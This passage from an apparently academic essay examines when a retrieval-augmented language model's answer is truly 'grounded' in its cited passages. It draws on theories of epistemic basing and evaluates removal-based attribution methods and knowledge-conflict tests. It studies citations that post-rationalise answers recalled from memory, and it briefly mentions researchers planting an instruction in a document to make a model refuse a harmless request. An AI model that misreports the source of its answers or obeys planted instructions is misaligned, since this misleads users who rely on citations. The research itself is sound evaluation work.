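In a further experiment, the model received a longer record of its past attempts on the compiler task. Average success fell from 33.3% with five past rounds to 20.0% with ten, which Chacón Sartori takes as another sign that the outputs aren't based on accumulated evidence. But success fell from 50% to 0% on one program and rose from 0% to 40% on another, so the longer record apparently changed what the model did. The model may have used the evidence badly rather than ignored it.

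Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can show only that such failures are possible. The narrower claim that a coherent explanation is poor evidence of what produced an output is well supported, and it applies to citations too.

### The 2024 definition

Wallat and colleagues defined citation faithfulness in 2024. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if:

1. a is one of the documents that the model retrieved;
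2. a supports s;
3. a has a causal impact on s.

All five Racim replies meet the first two conditions, so whether each counts as grounded depends on the third. That condition correctly includes reading and excludes recall, but it wrongly includes triggered recall, because the model would not have produced the date without the entry. Like a simple causal account of basing, the condition is too weak because it places no restriction on *how* the document has its effect.

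When the model both reads and recalls the date, whether its answer is grounded depends on what "causal impact" means. A common test is whether the answer would have been different without the document. As with So-Hyun's two reasons for her belief about the dog, removing either source alone would change nothing. By this test, neither source had a causal impact on the answer, even though the model read the date in the entry.

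Wallat and colleagues call their definition "somewhat abstract" and add two more concrete conditions that a faithful citation should meet. One is that if someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either give a different statement or reach the same one differently, for example from memory. This condition handles both difficult cases better than the definition does. If the model was both reading and recalling, altering the date leaves memory as the only source of the old date, so the process changes even if the answer doesn't. In triggered recall, altering the date changes neither the process nor the answer, because Omar's name still triggers the same memory.

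Triggered recall therefore meets the definition but fails a condition that Wallat and colleagues expect every faithful citation to meet. The obvious fix is to require a causal impact on the statement from the supporting information in the document, not just from the document. Anyone applying the revised definition would sometimes have to examine how the model produced its output as well as the output itself.

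Their other condition is that adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same. They used it in an experiment to look for post-rationalisation, but it doesn't help with the five cases, because a model that always recalls Racim's date could attach the same citation every time.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, use a stricter definition, on which a faithful citation occurs only when the model's computation "genuinely used the cited document to construct the answer". This seems to exclude triggered recall, but "genuinely" does much the same work here as "nondeviant" did in Moser's account of basing, and it needs explaining just as much.

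### Three accounts, five cases

The table shows whether each account counts the model's answer as relying on the date in the entry. The doxastic column uses the strong version, on which regarding a reason as good is enough to count as relying on it. In that column, the citation stands in for the meta-belief.

| How the model produced the answer | Causal | Counterfactual (Swain) | Doxastic (strong) |
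|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall | No | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall with a standby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Triggered recall | No, if the account excludes deviant causes | Only if the model would otherwise have read the date | Yes |

The strong doxastic account can't distinguish the cases, because the model cites the entry in all of them. Korcz's version, which requires the reason and the belief to help cause the meta-belief, is little better, because post-rationalisation can meet an equivalent requirement. The model recalls the date, finds the same date in the entry and cites the entry, so the recalled date and the entry both help produce the citation. A weaker doxastic account like Audi's also requires the reason to cause the belief, so its results match the causal column.

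For recall, the result of the counterfactual test depends on what we hold fixed, as it did with Lehrer's lawyer. If the entry was buried in a long input, removing the memory leaves the model without a usable source. But Swain has us hold the answer fixed, and one way to do that would be to shorten the input so that the model could find the date. The table assumes that the input is unchanged.

The causal and counterfactual accounts clearly differ on recall with a standby. On Swain's account, the model relied on the entry even though it didn't use it. This has some merit, because if a developer replaced the model with a smaller one that could not recall Racim but read equally well, the answer would stay the same.

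However, people who maintain a document collection usually worry more about the documents changing than about the model forgetting, and a standby doesn't help with corrections. The causal verdict is therefore better if "grounded" is supposed to tell users that the answer came from the document.

### Turning McCain's conditions into measurements

McCain's three conditions for basing suggest what someone might measure to establish reliance in the causal sense:

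- **Direct cause.** Keep the rest of the entry and the model's recall fixed, change the date, and see whether the answer changes. Repeat this with recall switched off.
- **Actual cause.** Find out whether the date in the entry contributed to the answer on this particular run.
- **Sufficiency.** Switch recall off and see whether the entry alone still produces the answer.

Switching recall off is difficult in practice. A researcher could approximate it with an entry about an invented painter, whose birth date the model can't have memorised. That would show that the model can read such entries, but not that it read the entry in question. Nor does a correct closed-book answer show that the model used its memory when it had the passages. Abbas and colleagues found 220 values that one model could produce without any passages. When they changed those values in the passages, the model followed the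 passages in 191 cases.

Recall with a standby meets two of the three conditions and fails only actual causation. The date in the entry would determine the answer if recall were off, so it is a direct cause, as is the incendiary device that failed in McCain's fire. The date would also be sufficient.

That condition must still allow the case where both routes are at work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCain's notion of causation sets redundant causes aside, so we may switch recall off to see what the entry contributes. But switching recall off must not start a reading process that was idle in the original run, or we would count that idle process as well. We can hardly tell from outputs alone whether it was idle, because the model gives the same date with the entry, without the entry, and with the entry but no memory, whether reading was active or idle in the original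 run. A researcher would need evidence from inside the model, for instance from activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see which ones carry the date into the answer.

### A proposal: four terms instead of one

"Grounded" could mean any of several things that need different evidence. The following vocabulary is a proposal, not established usage. It replaces the one word with four more specific descriptions of an answer:

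1. *Supported*: the passage, if true, gives good reason to accept the answer.
2. *Sensitive to the passage*: the answer would be different if the passage were missing or different in some stated way.
3. *Produced by what the passage says*: the model took the answer from the relevant information in the passage.
4. *Correctly reported as so produced*: the system presents the passage as the source of the answer, and the model did take the answer from what it says.

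All five Racim answers are supported. Reading and triggered recall are both sensitive to removing the entry, but triggered recall isn't sensitive to correcting the date, so it is important to state which change was made. The entry's content produced the answer only in reading and in the case with both routes. The citation is correct about the source in those two cases, although in the second it leaves out memory's contribution.

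The descriptions become harder to establish further down the list, but only the last one guarantees the one before it. An answer with two sufficient sources isn't sensitive to losing one of them. If the model misreads the entry and gives Omar's date of birth as Mohammed's, the entry's content produced the answer but doesn't support it.

Correct reporting can also be luck. In the small model that van Dort and Heuss studied, one process may decide whether to cite while another, running in parallel, produces the answer. Such a citation could name the right source just as Butch's stuck scale gave the right weight. It would be accurate for that answer but give users little reason to trust the system's next citation. A system can also be accurate about answers that didn't come from a passage. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should say so or leave out the citation.

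*ProvenAI* (2026) offers some precedent for separating these questions. It scores whether an answer is correct, whether the cited titles match those the dataset lists as supporting it, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. The last score measures one kind of sensitivity, but none of the three establishes that a document's content produced the answer.

### Is support enough?

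A reader who wants to know when Racim was born may not care where the model got the date. If the entry is reliable and gives the date, she can open it and confirm the answer.

Abbas and colleagues object that a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. They also write that a passage has no "confirmatory power" for a claim it agrees with but didn't produce. This seems too strong. The entry is evidence of Racim's date of birth whether or not the model used it. If the model learned the date from an independent biography, the agreement between the two sources is some extra evidence that the date is right.

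The better reply is that a model answering from memory will keep giving the old date after the encyclopaedia corrects it. A good support check would catch the mistake, because the corrected entry no longer supports the old date, but Abbas and colleagues found that common checks may not. They changed a value in the passages and ran an entailment classifier on the new answers. It did no better than chance at separating answers that kept the remembered value from those that followed the passages, and three other classifiers did no better.

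Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a structural limit, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary passages but not these altered ones. None of the passages cited for the remembered values still contained those values, so an accurate classifier should have detected the mismatch. The result looks more like a weakness of the classifiers. Even a perfect check would reveal a stale answer only after the passage was corrected, and someone who maintains the collection would like to know beforehand whether corrections will reach the answers.

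A supported answer can also rest on selective citation. Suppose the retriever finds three entries on Racim, one that gives the year as 1896 and two that give a different year. A model that would have answered 1896 from memory could cite the entry that agrees and ignore the other two. The cited entry would fully support the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn that the sources conflict.

How much this matters depends partly on how often models answer from memory when they have passages. Abbas and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion parameters, all small by current standards, and estimated that 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four largest models, at least 89% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as among claims that followed the passages. The estimates of how many claims came from memory are uncertain because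 a model might use a passage but resist a change to it. They also rose when the false dates were further from the true ones.

It also depends on the cost of a mistake. Abbas and colleagues consider a system that flags answers it suspects of coming from memory. If missing such an answer is c times as costly as wrongly flagging a good one, flagging is worthwhile only if

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

where precision is the share of flagged answers that really came from memory. If the two mistakes are equally costly, more than half the flags must be right. Their best detector reached 45%, so flagging did more harm than good. If a miss is five times as costly, one correct flag in six is enough to break even, and flagging reduced the total cost for one model by up to 46%.

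The objection therefore stands for many ordinary uses. Someone looking up a single fact can check the source, and an editor who wants references for a finished article needs passages that support what it says. A system that writes first and searches for sources afterwards suits the editor, even though Wallat and colleagues class such citations as unfaithful by design. It would be more accurate to call them supporting sources than the origin of the text.

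Support isn't enough for a hospital that needs answers to change when it updates its drug guidance, or for a company that has told a model to answer only from its current policies. Support is also a weaker safeguard in law and medicine because the documents can be too complex for a simple check, as Wallat and colleagues point out. A patient who can't tell whether a clinical guideline supports an answer has to trust the system that produced it, so it matters to her whether the system used the guideline.

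## What does removing a passage show?

One way to test whether an answer depended on a passage is to delete the passage and see whether the model still gives the answer. Many methods for computing attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, do some version of this. The result depends on the model as well as the texts, so it comes closer to measuring reliance than a support score does. But if the model could also have answered from memory, it may give the same answer after the deletion even if it had relied on the passage.

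### The leave-one-out score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. We can therefore measure the effect of deleting a passage even if the model goes on giving the same answer. The leave-one-out score of a passage is

score = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages but this one)

where "answer" is the answer the model originally gave and the logarithms are natural. A positive score means that the answer is less likely without the passage, and a score of 0 means that deleting the passage makes no difference.

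Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has no memory of Mohammed Racim's date of birth. It answers "24 June 1896" with probability 0.97 when it has his encyclopaedia entry and 0.02 when it doesn't, so the entry scores log 0.97 − log 0.02 = 3.88. If the model had instead learned the date in training and would give it without the entry with probability 0.90, the entry would score log 0.97 − log 0.90 = 0.07.

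The score is about fifty times higher when the date is unknown, but the model may have read the date in the entry in both cases. The low score shows that the model had another way to get the date, but not which way it used.

Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computation, because the model must run once with the full input and once more for each part removed. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made it more than 300 times faster with a set of approximations. They reuse the calculations for the text before the deletion. They delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. They also use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the larger model's scores.

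The smaller model's estimates correlated well with the larger model's scores in their tests, but they may be too high for some passages. Larger models usually retain more information from training, so a small model may need a passage to produce an answer that the large one could produce without it.

### Removing many sentences at random

Deleting one passage at a time doesn't reveal what happens when several are missing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random combinations instead. Their method has four steps:

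1. Divide the input into sentences and delete each one with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to give its original answer from the sentences that remain.
3. Repeat this with new random deletions, at least 32 times in their experiments.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present.

The linear model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

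where p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of sentence i. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model because it has no upper or lower limit, unlike a probability. The fitting procedure favours weights of exactly zero, since most answers depend on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs down. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

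The method works well when the model would be very unlikely to give the answer without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents, such as one telling the model to refuse a harmless request. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score for the resulting answers more than 95% of the time.

Deleting a sentence can mislead because it can change the meaning of those that remain. Suppose a text says, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If we delete the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

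The other problem arises when a model infers one statement from another, as when it writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. ContextCite keeps the first statement in place when it scores the second, so deleting the year of birth from the source makes little difference to the age, even though the age ultimately comes from the source. McCain's account of basing had the same difficulty with Sally's chain of inferences from the rain to the trains.

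### Two copies of the same passage

Retrieved passages often repeat each other. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that a single long visual document often contains the same fact in several places, and that masking only one of those places hides the answer's dependence on the fact.

Suppose the input contains two copies of the Racim entry, A and B, and the model has no memory of the date. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value v of a set of passages be 1 if the model gives the date when it has only those passages, and 0 if it doesn't:

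v(none) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1, v(A and B) = 1

The leave-one-out score of A is v(A and B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B also scores 0. The date can only have come from the entries, but neither gets any credit because the other is enough to produce the date on its own. This is called overdetermination. The same problem arises in dividing credit among cooperating AI agents. In a case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reference calculation credited one agent with 3 points, but leave-one-out gave it 0.

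The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this result. We add the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one contributes. If A comes first, it adds 1 and B adds 0. If B comes first, it adds 1 and A adds 0. Each copy therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines such a score for retrieved documents.

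ContextCite also gives each of two copies a score of 0.5 if we apply it to these simplified values and ignore its preference for zero weights, because the model always gives the date when A is present and gives it half the time when A is absent. But the score shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, deleting one changes the answer only if the other nine are also missing, which happens in one in 512 random deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be a poor fit when many sources contain the same information.

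Now suppose the model also remembers the date and would give it without any passages. Then v(none) is 1, and so are all the other values. Adding a passage never changes the value, whatever the order, so every method gives every copy a score of 0.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | ContextCite (simplified) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, no memory of the date | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten copies, no memory of the date | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
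| Two copies, and memory is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference that all the passages make together. They split credit among duplicate passages, but if the model is just as likely to give the same answer from memory alone, the values add up to zero.

Suppose researchers could switch off memory as easily as they delete text, and counted it as another source. With a single entry, if either source alone was enough to produce the answer, memory and the entry would each get 0.5, whether the model used both or only recalled the date. A Shapley value depends only on which combinations of sources can produce the answer, so it wouldn't distinguish a source the model used from one it could have used.

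Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think repeating a passage shouldn't earn it any credit. Their score, RISE, measures how much information each part of the input provides about the output, given all the other parts. They illustrate the idea with a traveller looking for a café. One person tells the traveller to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third recommends turning right. The traveller turns left, and Sengupta and colleagues say a good explanation should mainly credit the first person.

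Their score doesn't give this result, though. They prove that exact duplicates both get 0, since the first person's advice adds nothing to the second person's either. To credit the first person, we would need to know whose advice the traveller acted on, and measuring how much information each person provided doesn't show that. In their tests of overlapping passages with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, RISE gave the same results as leave-one-out. RISE may be useful for finding redundant text, but a score of 0 doesn't mean the model ignored the passage.

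### Training facts into a model

Trinh and colleagues tested what happens to attribution scores when a model learns what the passages say. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages. Three came from a collection they later trained the models on, and three from a collection they left out of this training. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and joined them into a single document, keeping a record of where each one came from.

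They then fine-tuned (further trained) three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on the first collection. Without passages, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed to answer the questions.

Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods before and after the training: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM (which combines leave-one-out with the effect of a passage on its own) and TokenShapley (which calculates Shapley-style scores from the model's internal values). They compared the passage rankings from before and after on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Consistency was only 0.34 to 0.56. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer tended to fall after training. TokenShapley's scores changed less, but its rankings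 were still unstable, at 0.42 to 0.46.

They also checked whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training collection. Half of the passages did, so guessing would be right half the time. They converted each method's scores into labels, assuming that a relevant passage contains something the model learned in training if removing it has little effect. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. Moving the cut-off between high and low scores didn't help on the two smaller models.

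Standard evaluations can miss this weakness. One common measure is how well a method's scores predict the effect of random deletions. ContextCite scored 0.97 out of 1 on it for Llama on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. But this measure also relies on deletion, so a method can score well without distinguishing what the model remembered from what it read.

Trinh and colleagues think a good method should rank the passages the same way whether or not the model already knows what they say. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead expect a supporting passage to get a low score if the model learned the fact in training and answers without using the passage.

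If the score is supposed to measure how much the answer *needed* the passage, it should fall when the model learns the fact, and the unstable rankings aren't necessarily an error. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues' description combines needing the passage with using it, and these don't always occur together. A model may know a fact and still take it from the passage, as most of the answers in Abbas and colleagues' experiment suggest. The passage would then get a low score even though the model relied on it.

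### How far the result reaches

Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for pretraining, the much longer training on which a model's general knowledge depends. Trinh and colleagues chose it because developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't be sure what a model learned from it. But a model may recall facts from brief fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared in many documents during pretraining. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the models process texts about cybersecurity, which could alter the rankings even for facts they hadn't learned. A comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would help separate these effects.

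A bigger limitation is that the labels record which passages came from the training collection, not which source the model used for its answer. If a fine-tuned model reads the answer in a passage from that collection, the passage is still labeled "memory", so a perfect detector of reliance would credit the passage and be marked wrong. Irrelevant passages cause a similar problem, because each one must get one of the two labels even if the model used nothing from it, whether read or remembered. The near-chance results therefore show that the scores don't reveal whether a passage's content was in the training data, but they are weaker evidence about whether the scores reveal reliance.

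Abbas and colleagues tested this more directly. They labeled each answer by whether it followed a number in the passages when that number was changed. They then measured how well removal scores separate answers that follow the passages from those that stay with memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing all the passages at once scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which they ran on only one model, scored 0.51.

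A proposed explanation for why deletion does poorly is that it removes support for every possible answer at once and doesn't force the model to choose between them. If the same number is available from another passage or from memory, deleting the passage hardly lowers that number's probability, whichever source the model used.

Measuring only the number in question instead of the whole sentence gave better results. The effect of removing all the passages on the model's certainty about that number separated the answers with a score of 0.79 on average. For one model, the score was 0.81 for numbers it couldn't produce closed-book, but only 0.65 for those it could. The paper concludes that even this improved measure reflects what the model knows more than what it used.

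### Training citations by removal

Removal can also serve as a training signal. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use it to teach models to choose better citations without human annotations. For a statement s that cites a set of sentences E from an input C, they add two quantities:

drop = log p(s | C) − log p(s | C without E)

hold = log p(s | E alone) − log p(s | C)

The drop measures whether the statement needs the cited sentences, and the hold measures whether those sentences are enough. The terms for the full input cancel, which leaves

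reward = log p(s | E alone) − log p(s | C without E)

The model generates up to ten citations for each statement, and Chuang and colleagues select the one with the highest reward. They then train the model to produce the selected citations rather than its original ones. Together, the two steps raised the average citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100.

The reward handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does because it can remove several sentences together. Suppose two sentences give Racim's date and the model hasn't memorized it. With the earlier probabilities, the reward is log 0.97 − log 0.02 = 3.88 for citing both sentences but 0 for citing only one, since the statement is equally likely given either.

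But when the model remembers the date, citing both earns only 0.07, so the reward gives little guidance about which sentences to cite, or whether to cite any. Trinh and colleagues mention SelfCite as a case where treating removal scores as evidence could mislead.

Chuang and colleagues say that citations should identify the sources a model actually uses. But the benchmark doesn't test this, because GPT-4o judges only whether the cited sentences support the statements. The gain from 73.8 to 79.1 therefore means that the citations support the statements better. This is still useful to readers, and it suggests that the sentences a statement depends on are often the ones that support it.

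The training also needed a correction for length, because the winning citations were slightly longer than the originals. Without it, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text. On one set of questions, precision was 77.9 before training, 62.9 after training without the correction, and 82.3 after training with it.

### Interpreting high and low scores

A high score means the model would have been much less likely to give this answer, in these words, without the passage. The passage therefore had some effect on the answer, which a support score can't establish. But the model may not have taken the fact from the passage.

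Triggered recall can produce a high score because deleting the Racim entry also deletes Omar's name. We can check for this by deleting only the date from the entry. If Omar's name triggers the memory, the model should still give the date.

The wording of the answer can also raise the score. Suppose a model can give the date without the entry but normally writes "June 24, 1896", and would write "24 June 1896" with a probability of only 0.10. The entry uses the second form, and including it in the input raises that probability to 0.97. The entry scores log 0.97 − log 0.10 = 2.27, even if it changed only the order of the words. A tester can reduce this problem by adding the probabilities of all the ways of writing the date.

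Instructions also affect the score. If a developer tells a model to answer only from the documents, the model may withhold a memorized date when the entry is missing. The entry then gets a high score, possibly because its presence let the model answer under that instruction rather than because it supplied the date.

A low score means that the model didn't need the passage to give its answer, given everything else it had. The model may have ignored the passage, or it may have taken the fact from it even though a duplicate or its own memory could have supplied it. Deleting a citation because of a low score alone would be a mistake. Trinh and colleagues warn that a system could discard evidence that users need to check an answer.

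We can investigate a low score by deleting every passage that contains the fact. If the answer becomes unlikely, the model couldn't have answered from memory alone, and the remaining passages were supplying the fact when only one was removed. If the answer remains likely, the model can produce it from memory, and removal can't show whether it did so when the passages were present.

Removal is therefore most informative about facts that the model can't have memorised, such as recent events or the contents of a company's private files. If the model has memorised a fact, deleting the passage leaves only the memorised version, whereas altering the passage leaves two versions that the answer could follow.

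## What does changing the facts in a passage show?

In a conflict test, researchers change a fact in a passage so that it contradicts what the model remembers, then check whether the answer follows the passage or the memory. Reading and recall now lead to different answers, so we can tell them apart. But ordinary passages usually agree with what the model remembers, and the model may treat them differently.

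### The steps of a conflict test

A conflict test with the encyclopaedia entry on Mohammed Racim would go like this:

1. Ask for his date of birth without the entry and record the closed-book answer. Suppose it is 24 June 1896.
2. Replace the date in the entry with a false one, such as 9 March 1894, wherever it appears.
3. Ask again with the altered entry in the input.
4. Record whether the answer follows the passage (9 March 1894), memory (24 June 1896) or neither, for example because the model declines to answer.

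Repeating this for many questions gives a follow rate:

follow rate = P / (P + M + N)

where P, M and N are the numbers of answers that follow the passage, memory and neither. Some researchers leave N out of the denominator, which makes the rate higher.

The closed-book answer matters because a model that doesn't remember the fact has no answer of its own that could conflict with the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. When the questions were about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true answer. Many of them couldn't name the author without the false statement either, so this result doesn't by itself show a strong tendency to follow the passage.

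The follow rate also varies with the wording of the prompt. One model's use of memory changed by 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt asked a plain question or ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". A follow rate therefore describes a model only with the kind of prompt used to measure it.

Longpre and colleagues set out this kind of test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), where they replaced the name that answered a question with a different name. Neeman and colleagues used altered passages in DisentQA (2023). Zhang, Bornet and colleagues describe DisentQA in *HealthContradict* (2025) as a model that gives two answers to a question, one from the passage and one from memory.

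Early results seemed to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models Longpre and colleagues tested kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and found that models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to name swapping, which leaves the rest of the passage fitting the original answer. For instance, if Racim's entry also mentioned that he exhibited in 1917, a birth year of 1910 would look wrong.

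Fouilhé and colleagues provide some support for this. When they replaced their one-sentence false statements with fluent passages of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the false answer, typically by about 19 percentage points. But Longpre and Xie also tested different models, so the quality of the passages may not explain the whole difference.

### How often do models follow the passage?

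Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, divided equally into three groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. A false sentence came before each question. One version added nothing else. In another, the model first gave its closed-book answer, and the next message said that a new source disagreed and stated the false answer. In a smaller experiment with 100 of these questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

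The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, little-known subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 41% |
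| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 63% |

Instructions had the largest effect for most of the models. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five almost always gave the false answer. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely gave the false answer in response to the same kind of sentence. DeepSeek's 63% would be 71% if we left out the answers that matched neither source.

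The effect of fame is harder to interpret. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, and they presumably did better on well-known subjects. Some of the difference between the two middle columns may therefore reflect how many answers the models had already learned, rather than how often the false sentence overrode those answers. But missing knowledge doesn't explain every case where they followed the false sentence. In a version that included each model's earlier answer in the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98% of the questions it had answered correctly, Claude to 93%, and Llama to 57%.

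Instructions don't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what a model believed, then showed it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, a model might believe that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

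When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory, it gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When the prompt told it to go by the passage alone, it did about 31 points worse with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. So in both cases, the source it was supposed to ignore still influenced its answers. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question.

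In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 was much better at ignoring false sentences. It is a newer model, but the prompt also warned it about errors, and each document was a single sentence rather than a passage with supporting detail. These differences make it hard to know how well a similar warning would work in a real RAG system.

### Two ways to fail with a document

Altered passages are artificial, so it is useful to compare them with real documents that disagree. Zhang and colleagues collected 920 pairs of web pages on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. In each pair, one page agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. They asked models each question without a page, with the correct page and with the incorrect one, and defined two failure rates:

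over-reliance on memory = (wrong without a page and still wrong with the correct one) / (wrong without a page)

vulnerability to misleading context = (right without a page but wrong with the incorrect one) / (right without a page)

Over-reliance was 66.5% and vulnerability 58.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 38.3% and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama further trained on medical text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are more likely to fail by relying too much on memory than by following a misleading page.

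This is true of the rates but not of the number of failures. Both models were right about four times in five without a page, so there were many more right answers for an incorrect page to change than wrong answers for a correct page to fix. In total, the models switched to a wrong answer after seeing an incorrect page far more often than they kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct one.

"Over-reliance on memory" may also be the wrong name for some of these failures. The pages average 2,347 words, and Llama's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.0% when it was given the *correct* page. Over-reliance on memory doesn't explain why a model would change a right answer to a wrong one after being given the correct page. The model may have misread the page or lost track of the question, and the same could be true of some answers that were wrong both times.

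### Tests without a usable memory

In a conflict test, memory competes with the passage. Researchers can remove this competition by making up facts that the model can't have learned. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, did this while developing a way to store documents in a model's weights. For comparison, they also tested an unmodified model, Qwen3-4B, which simply read the documents in its input. Their tests rule out different explanations of a correct answer:

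- *Invented entities.* The passages describe people and things that don't exist. The model answered 91.4% of the questions correctly with the passage and 1.3% without it. Memory can't explain the difference.
- *Paired documents.* Two copies of a passage differ in a single made-up value, such as a name or date, and the question is the same. The model answered correctly for both copies in 88.6% of pairs. Since the rest of the passage is identical, only the value can explain why the answer changed.
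- *Unrelated passages.* The passage has nothing to do with the question. The model was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% without a passage, so merely having some text in its input didn't help.

The paired documents are particularly useful because they rule out explanations like triggered recall. In the Racim example, Omar's name would appear in both copies, so it couldn't explain why the model gave different dates for the two copies. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes the general point that keeping the question fixed and varying only the context separates a model's stored knowledge from the information it takes from the context.

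Zhong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B passages that contradicted well-known facts, for instance by putting a famous landmark in the wrong place. The model gave the passage's answer 84.7% of the time and the answer from its memory 11.9%. It followed passages with invented facts slightly more often, as one would expect if memory makes a model less likely to accept a passage that contradicts it, though the two tests used different questions.

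In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by testing each task in a factual and a fictitious version. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared twelve questions about each. Some questions required only finding a fact, and others required arithmetic, working with dates or other reasoning. They then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, using rules that kept events in order and totals consistent. The factual and fictitious versions therefore require the same reasoning, but only the factual one contains familiar facts.

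All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. But when models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they gave the corresponding real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time. Familiar facts evidently make a text easier to work with, but the errors seldom came from repeating a memorised answer.

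These scores show that models can answer most of the questions by reading, but not that they did so for the factual versions. A model that recalled every real answer from memory and read every invented one from the passage could also have a small gap between its two scores.

Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. In the half-replaced documents, familiar names appear next to false claims about them. This suggests that a passage that contradicts a model's memory causes a difficulty that ordinary and wholly invented passages do not.

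### From conflict to agreement

Suppose the model reads the altered entry and answers that Racim was born on 9 March 1894. It can evidently find the date in the entry, and it uses that date even though it has memorized a different one. This doesn't show that it also took the date from the original entry, because the false date may have changed how the model arrived at its answer.

Suppose a woman is writing down a friend's phone number from memory, with her address book open beside her. If the number in the book looks wrong to her, she copies it anyway, because she trusts the book over her memory. If it looks familiar, she keeps writing what she remembers. Changing the number in the book would therefore change what she writes, even though she doesn't copy from the book when the two numbers match.

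Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) make a similar objection in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They think that identifying an answer's source by creating a conflict confuses where the answer came from with how the model resolves the conflict.

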